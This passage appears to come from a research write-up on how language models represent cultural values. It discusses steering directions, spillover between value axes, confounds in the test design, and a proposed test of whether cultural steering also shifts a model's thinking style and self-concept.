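The test itself may also link the two axes. Homosexuality counts towards one axis and abortion towards the other, though people often discuss them together. Gemini wrote the first drafts of all the dilemmas, so the secular and self-expressive options may share a modern or permissive tone. A direction that captured this tone would move a model on both axes, even if the model represented the underlying values separately.

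The link also depended on the setting. Llama's spillover was .52 in legal dilemmas and .81 in workplace ones. If the models had one fixed internal map of values, the setting should matter less.

### Thinking style and the self

The two steering studies suggest that a model can have local knowledge that doesn't affect its default answers, and that some values are hard to change one at a time. Neither study tested thinking style or self-concept, so they don't show whether a direction that makes answers more Turkish or more traditional would also make a model pair cow with grass or describe people through their relationships.

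The inherited preference for "Freedom" or "Love" comes closest to the contrast between an independent and an interdependent self. But a high score for "Love" as the greatest thing ever does not describe a self, and a person with a strongly independent self could give the same answer.

A direct test would be to add a country's direction to a model's hidden states, then give the model unfamiliar triads, "I am" sentences and balanced statements about the self. If its answers on all three tasks moved towards those of people in that country, the model would have something like a connected cultural profile. There is reason to doubt this, since switching to Chinese moved GPT-4o's and ERNIE's triad choices in opposite directions.
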